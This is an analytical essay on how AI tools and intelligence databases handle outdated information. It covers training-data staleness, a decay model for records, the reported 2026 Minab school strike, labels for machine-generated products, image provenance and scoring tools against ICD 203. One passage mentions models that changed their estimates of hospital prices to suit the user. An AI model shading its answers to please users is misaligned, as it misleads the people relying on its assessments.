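| Generation | The program wrote the sentence | Today |
| End of training data | The language model's training text stops | Early 2026 |
| Last index update | Somebody last added documents to the collection the program searches | Last night |

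The analyst can learn almost nothing about the launchers from the three most recent dates. A collection that received new material last night may still contain no report on the garrison from after 2019.

Even the verification date can be misleading. If the person checking the record in June 2021 had no picture newer than the one from April 2019, she confirmed only that the record was right in April 2019. The relevant age of a fact is the time since the newest observation used to check it.

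Copying can make old facts look new. An imagery analyst reports the twelve launchers in 2019, and a colleague enters the number in a database. In 2023 another analyst writes an assessment of the brigade and cites the database. The drafting program then retrieves the assessment and repeats the number in the present tense. An endnote that gives the date of the cited source will correctly show 2023, although the number dates from 2019. The US sourcing rules partly guard against this by favoring the most original source, which here is the image report. Software can make the problem worse when it splits documents into passages, because the date may be in a heading that the language model never receives.

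### Old facts in a language model's answers

A language model can pick up an outdated fact from its training data or from a document the program retrieves for it.

Developers often publish a single date on which a model's training data end. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models' knowledge matched that date by checking which of several successive versions of the same documents each model fitted best. It often did not, because recent collections of web pages contain many old pages and developers' methods for removing duplicates leave near-copies of old versions behind. *Set the Clock* (Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues, 2024) similarly found that Llama 2, whose training data ran into 2022, mostly answered questions about changing facts with knowledge from earlier years, such as 2019. One likely reason is that a fact that held for a decade appears in far more text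 than the fact that replaced it last year.

Retrieving current documents helps, but old documents in the same collection can undo some of the benefit. *HoH*, a test by Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025), measured the effect of mixing outdated passages with current ones. The outdated passages lowered accuracy and could mislead models even when the current information was available.

A model may also repeat a document's error when it would have answered correctly without the document. For *ClashEval* (2024), Wu, Wu and Zou wrote more than 1,200 questions on subjects such as drug dosages and Olympic records, and altered the answers in the accompanying documents. The six models they tested replaced a correct answer with the document's wrong one more than 60 percent of the time. They did so less often when the altered answer was far from the correct one. An outdated record used to be true and is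 seldom that far off, so it is probably among the errors a model is more likely to repeat.

These experiments used models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may no longer hold. An analyst can test the model she has by giving it two reports that disagree about the number of launchers at the garrison, one dated 2019 and one dated 2026, and asking how many are there. She then swaps the dates and asks again in a new conversation. If the answer stays the same, the model probably isn't using the dates.

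Putting dates next to retrieved passages takes little effort. *FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) gave the model dated search results in chronological order and found that the order of the evidence affected how often the answers were right. But a model that always follows the newest document will treat a number from 2019 as current if an article reprints it this week. The date beside the passage should therefore be the observation date, if known.

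### How fast records go wrong

Suppose that facts of one kind change at a steady rate of r a year. Divide t years into n short periods. The chance of a change in any one period is about rt/n, so the chance of no change in any of them is about (1 − rt/n)ⁿ. As the periods get shorter, this approaches

chance that the record still holds = e^(−rt)

As an invented example, if about two in every hundred buildings change use each year (a rate of 0.02), the chance that a record of a building's use is still correct after seven years is e^(−0.14), or about 87 percent. An agency with 1,000 records of that age would have about 130 that were wrong, and they would look the same on the screen as the other 870. This assumes every record was correct to begin with. If only 95 percent were, about 83 percent would still be correct after seven years.

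This result can be used in the rule for deciding when to check. If a check takes 15 minutes and finds 80 percent of errors, rechecking a seven-year-old building record is worthwhile when acting on a wrong record would do more harm than losing about two and a half hours of work. For a one-year-old record, the threshold is about 16 hours. Both records need checking if someone may fire a missile at the building.

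An agency can estimate r by rechecking a random sample of old records. If 13 of 100 seven-year-old records are wrong, r is about 0.02, although with a sample that small it could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.01 to 0.03.

The model's weakest assumption is that records go out of date at a steady rate. An army that expects an attack moves its equipment, so records may go out of date fastest just before somebody needs them. An average rate also hides differences between sites. For example, if a base is giving up land, a building at its edge is more likely to change hands than one in the middle.

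### Why ships and buildings need different rules

A ship may stay at a berth for about a week on average, which corresponds to a rate of about 50 a year. The model then gives these figures:

| Age of the observation | Building still in the same use (r = 0.02) | Ship still at the same berth (r = 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | over 99.9% | 95% |
| 1 day | over 99.9% | 87% |
| 30 days | 99.8% | 2% |
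| 1 year | 98% | about 0% |
| 7 years | 87% | about 0% |

A day-old record of a ship is about as doubtful as a seven-year-old record of a building. If an agency set every record to expire after 30 days, analysts would trust ship positions that were almost certainly wrong. They would also make about 12,000 checks a year on 1,000 buildings to find some 20 changes.

A better rule starts from the share q of records that the agency wants to be right when they expire, and sets the limit at

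t = −ln(q) / r

For q = 95 percent, the limit is about two and a half years for the buildings and nine hours for the ships. Where a mistake would have very serious consequences, q should be higher, which makes the limit shorter.

A single record can also contain facts that change at different rates. A building's coordinates hardly ever change, its use changes occasionally, and the number of people inside changes by the hour. One "last updated" date can't show how old each of these facts is. If somebody corrects the spelling of the street, the date moves forward even though the entry for the building's use is as old as before.

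### The strike on the school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, American missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. Most of what follows comes from unnamed officials and other sources who spoke to Bloomberg and CNN, and the account may change when the inquiry is published.

The school's land was once part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, an elite branch of Iran's military. Satellite pictures from 2013 show a single compound, and pictures from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance for the school, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The walls and entrances were finished in 2017, according to Bloomberg's account, carried in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed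 an Iranian school* (2026). A picture from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

A US intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and in 2019 recorded remarks about them in a digital tool that had no connection to the database from which the military develops targets. The remarks never reached commanders. Others reviewed the same building several more times in later years, but nobody corrected the database. These details come from people who spoke to Bloomberg for the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). They describe remarks about changes at the site, but according to the headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the note identified the site as a school. The Bloomberg article also cites an earlier New York Times report that an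 analyst thought the building looked like a school and told one other person.

The target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), dates from the 1980s and often depends on people typing in the data. In 2020, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, described it as unable to meet current needs. The military's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, still treats it as the authoritative source for all target lists and for the lists of places not to strike. Its intended replacement, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS), automates more of the work but is years behind schedule. Both systems are now in use, and the Defense Intelligence Agency is responsible for them. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* traces the outdated intelligence to both databases.

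That intelligence still described the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) relates that, according to CNN's sources, much of the information behind the opening strikes was more than ten years old. The New York Times reported that targeting officials were using imagery last updated seven years earlier. If that is right, the imagery dated from about 2019 and should already have shown the fence and the play markings. In that case, the age of the imagery alone would not explain the mistake, and somebody must also have failed to compare it with the even older description of the site.

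Each review that left the site's description uncorrected may have made matters worse by putting a recent date on a false entry. It is not known whether this happened here. A July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), refers to the school's inclusion on "lists of verified targets". The word "verified" is of little use to an analyst who doesn't know which fact was verified and the date of the evidence.

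Analysts had not finished updating every record when the war began. Aydogan relates that, according to CNN's sources, analysts updated records of mobile and higher-threat sites first and left fixed sites such as the school largely unverified. The decay model supports part of that choice, because records of mobile things go wrong much faster. But fixed sites can't wait indefinitely, because at the invented rate of 0.02, about 18 percent of building records would be wrong after ten years. And a building that would be a target on the first day needed a new check, however slowly buildings change on average.

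The software for developing targets displayed warnings that information on possible targets was years old and needed rechecking, and adding such a site to the strike list required a senior officer's approval, according to sofokleous10.gr's *CNN* (2026), a Greek account of CNN's reporting. Senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved strikes, including the one that hit the school. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reports that two of CNN's sources gave the reason as "expediency" in the rush to supply targets and said the decision contributed directly to the strike.

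US forces were in a rush, hitting more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. People involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that work on proposed target lists, which had taken staff hours in earlier conflicts, took several minutes in the Maven Smart System. This Palantir software combines more than 150 sources of data to help commanders plan and run operations, and it is broader than the object detection that NGA runs under the Maven name.

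Some staff at Central Command, which carried out the attack, expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, according to the officials in the Los Angeles Times account. The officials thought this relied too much on the system's AI. It isn't clear why the staff expected it. Palantir denies fault. It says it isn't responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that no evidence points to its software as the cause. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data, but added that users' understanding of such tools often differs from what the contracts specify.

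The two accounts of the warnings are hard to reconcile. If staff were waiting for software to flag old data, and software had flagged it, the flags may have appeared in a system those staff did not use or reached only the officers who approved the list. Commanders could also have seen the warnings and assumed that a later stage would catch any real problem. The published accounts don't show which of these happened.

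The Minab site also got no review from the teams that worked on reducing harm to civilians. Hegseth had cut those teams, and Central Command's had shrunk from ten people to one. The officials said that such reviews had become routine but were not mandatory, and that one might not have raised a concern anyway. Commanders can also order "target vetting", an optional re-examination of the intelligence behind a target, including any new imagery and any disagreement about what the site is. A former senior intelligence official told Bloomberg that it would be "unthinkable" to skip this on the opening day of a campaign. Central Command did vet targets beforehand, but according to The Decoder's summary, nobody has established whether it used the optional process.

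Counts of the dead differ. The Los Angeles Times reported nearly 200 in June, then more than 150 in September, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media reported 168 children and 14 teachers killed. Amnesty International counted 156 dead, 120 of them children. Airwars (2026), which tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead and at least 95 wounded at the school and an adjacent pharmacy.

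### What nobody has established

No published report shows that AI chose the school as a target. The site was already mislabelled as a military facility when it went into Maven with other potential targets, and it came out among those recommended for the first day. The software may have affected its place on the list. The Decoder, citing earlier reports, writes that Anthropic's Claude, a language model built into Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but that doesn't show what part Claude played in selecting the school. Amnesty International USA complained that the public had received no further information about any use of AI in the decision.

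Former officials have mostly faulted people and the records they keep. Former senior intelligence officials described to Bloomberg long-standing gaps in how the Pentagon analyses potential targets, and one recalled target data for Syria in the mid-2010s that was 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led the Pentagon's Maven project, said that a command had no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime, and concluded that the failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence".

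In March 2026, people briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times (2026) that they did not yet know why outdated information had been used or who had failed to check it. Investigators submitted their findings to Central Command in April. In October, Pentagon officials intended to hold the report at least until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contain provisions meant to force its release.

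There are also fewer independent sources than news stories. The Greek, Turkish, British and American accounts of bypassed warnings all rely on the same three CNN sources, so they count as one report. Bloomberg's account of overreliance on Maven relies on officials involved in the inquiry, and nobody outside it can yet check what they said against the inquiry's report. The age of the target data is better supported, because both organisations and The New York Times reported it, and anyone can look at the commercial satellite pictures.

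### What a recency cue has to do

The 2019 remark would have been a very good cue to recheck the building if it had appeared with the target record. Of the 1,000 seven-year-old building records from earlier, about 130 are wrong. Suppose, again with invented figures, that analysts have left a remark about changes on 80 percent of the wrong records and 5 percent of the right ones. Then 104 wrong records and about 44 right ones have a remark. A record with a remark has about a 70 percent chance of being wrong, compared with 13 percent for a record picked at random. Rechecking only the 148 records with remarks would cover 80 percent of the errors. But the remarks don't help the person choosing targets if they are kept in a separate system. At least two of the systems in which analysts record remarks on imagery have historically had no link to the target database, people familiar with them told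 Bloomberg.

When somebody copies a fact into another database, a target list or a drafted report, its date and any remarks need to stay attached. The simplest way to do this in machine-written text is to put the observation date in the sentence, as in "The garrison housed twelve launchers in April 2019." An analyst reading that can see at once that she needs a newer picture.

The analyst also has to be able to see when nobody has checked a record's age. If a display puts a warning on old records and nothing on the others, she may assume that a record without a warning is current, when the software may simply not check for age. Some Central Command staff reportedly made roughly this mistake about Maven. It is a form of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of looking for evidence oneself. Every record should show an observation date or the words "date unknown".

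Warnings become less effective when they appear on nearly everything. If every building record more than ten years old carried a warning, and the rate of change were 0.02 per year, a little over 80 percent of the records just past that age would still be right. An officer who overrode a hundred such warnings would usually find that nothing had gone wrong, and might reasonably conclude that the warnings meant little. It would help to rank them by the chance that the record is wrong and the harm an error would cause. The record of a walled-off building next to a base, with an analyst's remark attached, would then rank near the top.

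The warnings in the targeting software required a senior officer to approve each site, but approval takes seconds and adds no information about the building. A stronger rule would keep a site off the strike list until somebody entered the date of a newer observation and what it showed. Commanders would probably still need a way to override the rule for a threat that can't wait, and they could record the reason for each site.

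Such a rule takes a lot of staff time. At 15 minutes each, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one shift for about 31 analysts, which seems feasible before a planned attack. But the work can take far longer, because somebody may first have to obtain new pictures. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, the military began updating several thousand old target records there, and the critical ones alone took more than a year. An agency that waits for a crisis to start rechecking will probably have to either delay or use old data.

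Some targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated comparison with public sources such as Google Maps could find anomalies for a person to review, and the Pentagon announced a similar project in June. After the strike, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many outdated records they miss, and without that figure staff have no better basis for relying on them than they had for relying on Maven in February.

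The military could measure it with a version of the reliance drills described earlier. Staff would include in an exercise some outdated records of sites they know have changed. They would then count how many of these records the software flags, how many flagged records officers approve anyway, and how many unflagged records anyone questions.

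## Labels that tell readers a machine made the product

An observation date helps only readers who can see it, and the same is true of the fact that software, rather than a person, interpreted an image. By June 2025, NGA had begun printing that fact on its products.

### What NGA's template shows

Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’* reports that Whitworth, then the agency's director, described the new template at a conference that month. The template goes around every AI-generated product and bears the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The products reach the commanders of US forces around the world, the defense secretary and the president. Whitworth wanted these readers to know that no person had worked on the product, so that they could judge it, ask questions and understand the risk. He suggested that NGA was the first of the 18 US intelligence agencies to use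 such a label routinely.

What triggers the label is less clear. Whitworth called the labelled products "100 percent machine-generated", but he also said that the template has a matrix showing whether software interpreted the image or sent out the product. Software that interprets an image might mistake a fuel truck for a launcher, which is a very different risk from sending an analyst's report to the wrong person. According to an NGA spokesperson, software fills in the annotation from information in the product. The agency has not released the template or its full wording, so outsiders can't tell how much human work exempts a product. An analyst's two-second glance at a detection before release might be enough to remove the label, even though it adds almost nothing.

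NGA has announced no change to the label in its main public statements on AI since then. Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, who became director in November 2025, did not mention the label in her *Testimony* to Congress the following April (Bredenkamp, 2026). In May she promised a new AI framework that would cover governance, among other things, according to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the framework was still on its way in mid-June. It may include new rules for labels.

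### What a fuller label would add

As Whitworth described it, the template shows what kind of work the software did. He did not say that it gives the model's version, the date of the data, the error rate, or whether a person checked the result. The phrase "no human hands" implies that nobody did. Yet in the same speech he said that a person may need to double-check a model's work in targeting, warning and navigation safety, so readers of products on those subjects would want to know whether anyone had.

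NGA already collects some of this information. By May 2025 it had accredited two AI models and set criteria for its own "model card", as Whitworth told an industry audience. A model card is a standard record of a model's training data, limitations and intended use, and software could copy the relevant lines from it onto each product. For an invented count of missile launchers, the result might look like this:

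| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Finding | 12 possible missile launchers at the northern garrison |
| Image taken | October 1, 2026, in snow |
| Work done by software | Found and counted the vehicles, wrote the caption, sent out the product |
| Human check | None |
| Model | Launcher detector, version 3.2, accredited for desert only |
| Error rate | In a test on 2,000 winter images, 40 of every 100 flags were false |
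| Known weakness | Mistakes fuel trucks for launchers |

If the test images resemble this one, only about 7 of the 12 flags are likely to mark real launchers. A reader who saw only the label "machine-generated GEOINT" would have no reason to suspect this, because a far more reliable count from the desert would have the same label.

A president won't read seven lines on every product, but most of the content fits in two sentences: "Software found 12 possible launchers in a snowy image from October 1, of which about 7 are probably real. Nobody has checked them." The rest could go behind a link for the analysts who need it.

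The label also has to stay with the content when it is reused. An analyst may copy the number 12 from the product into her own report, which doesn't have the template. Under the sourcing rules described earlier, she should cite the model, but the citation will normally be in an endnote, and a busy reader may see only the number.

### What an AI label does to readers

Experiments on AI labels have mostly tested how members of the public respond to news or political messages. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated, Even If True or Human-Made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two such experiments, with 4,976 American and British participants. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or a machine had written them. The effect was about a third as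 large as that of labelling a headline false.

A drop of that kind makes readers more cautious but no better at telling right reports from wrong ones. The reassuring badge described earlier has the reverse effect on caution, also without improving their judgment. If an official received 80 right reports and 20 wrong ones, and a label cut her acceptance of both kinds from 90 to 80 percent, she would accept eight fewer right reports and two fewer wrong ones.

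Altay and Gilardi traced the scepticism to an assumption that AI had written the labelled headlines entirely, with no human supervision. That assumption is correct for a product made without human involvement, but the label misleads readers when a news site has only used AI to tidy up a reporter's headline. Some extra caution about a fully automated product may be justified, but how much depends on the error rate, which readers don't know.

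*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, a 2025 paper by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly 95 percent of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far opinions moved or how accurate people thought the message was.

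The two results may not conflict. A headline gives readers little to judge besides its source, whereas they can judge a message with an argument on the argument itself. "Expert AI model" is also a more flattering description than "AI-generated". If the first explanation is right, a bare detection in an image is closer to the headline, and a fluent machine-written assessment is closer to the policy message. The label would then affect readers least when the prose is most persuasive. Nobody seems to have tested this on intelligence officials.

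Labeling some products can also change how readers judge the unlabeled ones. *The Implied Truth Effect* (Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, 2020) reports this for warnings that fact-checkers disputed a story. Among 5,271 online workers, those who saw warnings on some false headlines rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. They apparently took a missing warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline. In a second study, with 1,568 people, the researchers also marked some true headlines as verified. The effect then disappeared and even reversed slightly, because people no longer took a missing label as a sign of approval.

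A notice that AI made something is milder than a notice that it is disputed, so the effect may be weaker, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose that NGA releases 1,000 products, that software interpreted the images for 400 of them, and that the label appears only on the 100 of those made without human involvement. Software then interpreted the images for 300 of the 900 unlabelled products. A reader who assumes that a product without a label is human work will be wrong about one unlabelled product in three. Labelling every product, including those where an analyst interpreted the images, would remove the ambiguity with little extra effort.

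### When the label is all a decision-maker sees

Senior officials may react more strongly than the public. Between June 2023 and January 2024, CETaS interviewed or held focus groups with 30 British analysts, assessment staff and other officials. It also ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials handled an invented threat to an election, using reports supposedly based on the output of a machine-learning classifier.

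The 16 participants scrutinised these reports much more than they normally would other intelligence. All were uneasy about models whose results nobody could interpret, and they asked for corroboration from sources they could understand. They trusted AI more to identify that something had happened than to establish why. A few wanted to know how the system had performed before and how its developers had trained and tested it. These better-informed officials led the discussion, which shut others out of parts of it, and one felt they knew too little about AI to make a decision.

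An official who learns only that a machine was involved may therefore hold back without being able to tell whether caution is warranted. The exercise can't show whether the extra scrutiny led to better decisions, because the intelligence was invented and the officials knew researchers were watching. That scrutiny may also have eased somewhat since then as officials became more familiar with AI. CETaS expected this and suggested that special briefings on AI might eventually become unnecessary.

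Even so, the people CETaS interviewed generally thought that most finished products need only state that AI was used. They reasoned that an analyst has already taken the model's error rates into account in her judgement. This is a good reason for a short label on a report that an analyst signs, but not on NGA's fully automated products. Nobody has allowed for the errors in those, so readers need the error rates to do it themselves.

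CETaS proposes a way of passing on such figures without the mathematics. The analyst condenses technical measures, such as error rates and the origin of the training data, into two: the model's accuracy and its past consistency. She then combines these into a single rating of "statistical confidence", which helps her choose a term from the Probability Yardstick, a British list that ties each phrase to a range of probabilities. "Likely", for example, means 55 to 75 percent, and "almost certain" means 95 percent or more. A single flag from the launcher detector would then be "almost certain" to be right in the desert and "likely" to be right in snow. An official with no knowledge of machine learning can use these terms to distinguish two products that would carry the same NGA label.

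Under a single rating, a detector that is excellent in the desert and poor in snow could score the same as one that is mediocre everywhere, though an official would want to treat the two very differently. CETaS therefore recommends giving officials a plain assessment first, technical detail on request, and short expert briefings before major decisions. It does not want a label for every use of AI, because a notice could be a distraction where the software only helped to corroborate a source, and a lot of detail about a tool might lead officials to give it too much weight. It asked the British government to set the threshold for labelling. American practice seems no more settled. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence But Not the System Around It* lists the level of confidence that should accompany machine-generated insights among its open questions.

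### Signed records for incoming images

An agency can label its own machine-made products, but it can't expect an adversary to do the same. In December 2025, after a minor earthquake in England, somebody posted an AI-generated picture of a badly damaged railway bridge in Lancaster. Network Rail stopped the trains until it had inspected the bridge, which delayed 32 services (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination of Real and AI-Generated Images*). Stopping the trains was probably right, since a collapse would have been far worse than a delay. An intelligence analyst often can't check a picture by sending somebody to the site.

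A signed origin record lets the maker of an image vouch for it. The most widely used standard comes from an industry group, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, and the US National Security Agency recommended it in January 2025 together with British, Canadian and Australian agencies. It works roughly as follows:

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters derived from the image data. Changing even one pixel would produce a different hash.
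2. It puts the hash into a record with other details, such as the time and the model of camera.
3. It signs the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm the signature, but only the private key can produce it.
4. It attaches the signed record to the file, along with a certificate in which a recognised authority confirms whose key it is.
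5. If somebody later crops the picture in compatible software, the software adds a second signed record that describes the change and refers back to the first.
6. The analyst's software recalculates the hash, compares it with the one in the record, and checks the signature and the certificate.

The result, like the provenance graphs described earlier, is a history of the item, with signatures that make tampering evident. If every check succeeds, the analyst knows that the holder of a particular key signed the image and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the image shows what it seems to show. A camera will sign a photograph of a decoy launcher or of a screen displaying a generated image, and someone who steals a key can use it to sign any image.

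A valid record is good evidence of a file's origin, but a missing record is much weaker evidence. Many cameras don't create one, many websites strip it out when they resize a picture, and a screenshot is a new file without the old file's history. An informant may also delete the record to protect himself. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 incoming images are AI-generated, that 5 percent of the real photographs arrive with a valid record, and that none of the generated images do. Then 955 images have no record, of which 100 are generated, so finding no record raises the chance that an image is generated only from 10 percent to 10.5 percent. If 95 percent of real photographs arrived with a record, finding none would raise the chance to 69 percent. Until records are that common, an analyst should treat a missing one as almost no evidence that an image is generated.

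### Judging images by eye

For most incoming pictures, then, analysts have to rely on other methods. Automated detectors help, but compressing, cropping or resizing an image makes them less accurate, and all three are very common online. Kamali and colleagues tested whether half an hour of training makes analysts better at spotting generated images themselves.

Thirty-two intelligence analysts employed by the US government each judged 40 images as real or AI-generated, took the training, and then judged 40 different ones, which produced 2,544 usable judgements. The images came from a set of 97, about half of them AI-generated, and all showed people, from close-up portraits to candid groups. An expert taught the analysts to look for impossible anatomy, waxy textures, objects that couldn't work, physically impossible shadows, and details that didn't suit the place or period. The expert also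 showed them real photographs with flaws, so that they would not treat every flaw as a sign of AI.

The published result is a gain of 9 percentage points from a starting accuracy of 72 percent. Kamali and colleagues attribute it mostly to real photographs, where they report a gain of 14 points, compared with 4 points for generated images. Both claims appear to be mistaken. Half of the analysts judged set A before the training and set B after it, and the other half did the reverse. The paper's regression results imply these accuracies:

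| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Set A | 72% (first group) | 78% (second group) |
| Set B | 68% (second group) | 73% (first group) |

Trained analysts did 6 points better than untrained analysts on set A and 5 points better on set B. The published 9 points is the second group's improvement, from 68 to 78 percent, minus the first group's, from 72 to 73 percent. Because both groups took the training, the subtraction cancels out its effect, and the remaining difference is mainly due to set A being easier than set B.

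The same comparison, broken down by image type, reverses the other finding. Accuracy rose from about 78 to 86 percent on generated images and from about 64 to 67 percent on real ones. The paper's remaining figures fit this reading better. In a separate analysis, the analysts had become better at telling the two types apart (p = 0.003) and, if anything, slightly more inclined to call an image generated. Average gains were 9.2 points for analysts with no forensic experience, 5.4 for those with less than a year and 2.0 for those with more than a year, which also comes to between 5 and 6 points overall.

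The training probably helped, though less than the paper claims. No group judged both sets without the training, so some of the gain may have come from practice. Unlike some earlier courses, it doesn't seem to have made the analysts worse at recognising real photographs. One earlier course, cited by Kamali and colleagues, raised people's accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5.

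An analyst with these skills would still raise many false alarms, because generated images are likely to be much rarer in her queue than in the experiment. If 20 of every 1,000 pictures are generated, a trained analyst would catch about 17 of them and wrongly suspect more than 300 real photographs, so only about one in twenty of her suspicions would be correct. Her suspicion is a reason to look for other evidence, such as a satellite image of the same bridge, rather than to throw the picture away.

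The participants also rated their confidence in each judgement from 1 to 5, but the paper doesn't report these ratings, so it is unclear whether they were more confident when they were right. No one tested them again days or weeks later. The generated images came from 2024 versions of Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and Firefly, and newer programs may no longer make the mistakes that the course taught the analysts to spot.

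## Scoring a system against analysts' own standards

Links, disclosed methods, dates and labels each cover part of what an analyst needs to know about a tool. An agency choosing between two tools also needs a way to compare them overall. One proposal is to grade the tools against the standards US agencies already use to grade their analysts.

### The nine standards

ICD 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards for finished intelligence. Agencies must review their products against these standards and train analysts in them every year. ODNI doesn't connect the standards to the four cues, so the last column is an interpretation.

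| Standard | What a product should do | Cues it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Describe the quality of its sources, data and methods | All four |
| Uncertainty | State how likely its main judgments are, how confident the analyst is, and why | Accessibility of methods, recency |
| Distinguishing | Separate reported facts from assumptions and judgments | Traceability |
| Analysis of alternatives | Assess other plausible explanations | Traceability, for the evidence behind each one |
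| Customer relevance | Address what the reader needs to know and what follows from it | None |
| Logical argumentation | Put the main message first, support it, and acknowledge important contrary evidence | Traceability |
| Consistency | Explain whether and why a judgment differs from earlier ones | Recency, provenance |
| Accuracy | Make the most accurate judgment the evidence allows, and make it clearly | Accessibility of methods |
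| Visualization | Use maps, charts or pictures where they help | None |

Sourcing covers methods and everything in the source descriptors discussed earlier. A single sourcing score could therefore hide that a system provides excellent links but no observation dates.

The uncertainty standard also defines "confidence" differently from how machine-learning engineers use it. In ICD 203, likelihood is the chance that something is true or will happen, and "likely" means 55 to 80 percent. Confidence describes how good the basis for a judgment is, and analysts may not combine a confidence level with a likelihood in one sentence. A detector's "confidence" of 0.62 is much closer to a likelihood. If the detector is well calibrated, an analyst could write that the object is "likely" a launcher. She should not turn the number into "moderate confidence", because it doesn't describe the quality of her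 evidence.

ICD 203 also requires analysis to be objective, independent of political considerations, timely, and based on all available sources. The requirement to use all available sources addresses the most common failure in SmartBook's summaries, which was leaving out important information. The objectivity requirement addresses the models that changed their estimates of hospital prices to suit the user. A scorecard based only on the nine tradecraft standards could miss both problems.

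ODNI has made at least two technical amendments to ICD 203 since 2015. One, from 2022, concerned the ombuds who hears complaints about biased or politicised analysis, and the other required the annual training. Neither changed the nine standards or mentioned AI. ODNI's list of current directives, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included ICD 203 in April 2026.

### Turning the standards into scores

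In *Artificial Intelligence Strategies for National Security and Safety Standards*, Blasch, Sung and colleagues (2019) proposed holding machine outputs to the same standards as human analysis. The same year, a team in a public-private exchange programme supported by ODNI and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) developed the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST).

As Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021), in *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, explain, an assessor scores a tool from 0 to 3 on each standard, using criteria adapted from the form DHS uses to evaluate human analysis. A 3 means that the tool can meet the standard, and a 0 means that it provides no information that would help to meet it. Suppose a tool reads 400 reports on the northern garrison and writes a one-page summary. An assessor might score it as follows:

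| Standard | What the invented tool does | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing | Links each sentence to a dated report, but doesn't describe the source's reliability | 2 |
| Uncertainty | Gives one confidence figure without explaining it | 1 |
| Distinguishing | Prints quotations and its own inferences in different colours | 3 |
| Analysis of alternatives | Gives only one explanation | 0 |
| Customer relevance | Lets the analyst choose the question and period | 2 |
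| Logical argumentation | Puts the main message first, but leaves out contrary reports | 1 |
| Consistency | Marks what has changed since the last summary, but not why | 2 |
| Accuracy | Writes clear statements, but provides no error rate | 1 |
| Visualization | Adds a labelled map and timeline | 3 |
| **Total** | | **15 of 27** |

The individual scores are useful to a developer, who can see that the tool offers no alternatives. The total is much less useful, because a tool that scored 0 for sourcing and accuracy and 3 for everything else would get 21, even though an analyst would have no good way to check its claims.

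The developer could also raise the total without making the summary more accurate. Suppose she explains the confidence figure (raising that score from 1 to 3), adds the reasons for changes (from 2 to 3), and includes a second hypothesis (from 0 to 2). The tool would then score 20, even if three in ten of its sentences still lacked support.

Blasch and colleagues scored three existing tools as examples. They call the results notional and leave users to decide what score is good enough. The Association of Chats to Tracks (ACT), which matches chat messages with movements in video, got 0 for alternatives. They considered this acceptable because real-time reporting leaves little time to offer options. ACT got 3 for accuracy because users could verify its results by eye. Such checks make errors easier to catch, but they don't show how often ACT is wrong. Another tool, WATCHMAN, got 3 for alternatives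 because it lists its top 20 assessments, though listing 20 doesn't mean that any of them are plausible.

### Two versions of the same tool

*Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (Salehi, Ba and colleagues, 2023) tested MAST on two tools, comparing a version of each built to score well with a version built to score badly. Two of the researchers, Blasch and Sung, had helped to develop MAST.

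One tool, READIT (Reporting Assistant for Defense and Intelligence Tasks), groups news articles by topic and summarises them. Of its two versions, the richer one included the original articles behind the summaries, an interactive timeline, and numbers showing how closely topics were related. A separate page described the models, their training data, possible biases and how the developers had tested them. The plain version was closer to a black box. It had summaries without the original articles, a timeline that users could not click on, and colours instead of numbers to show how closely topics were related.

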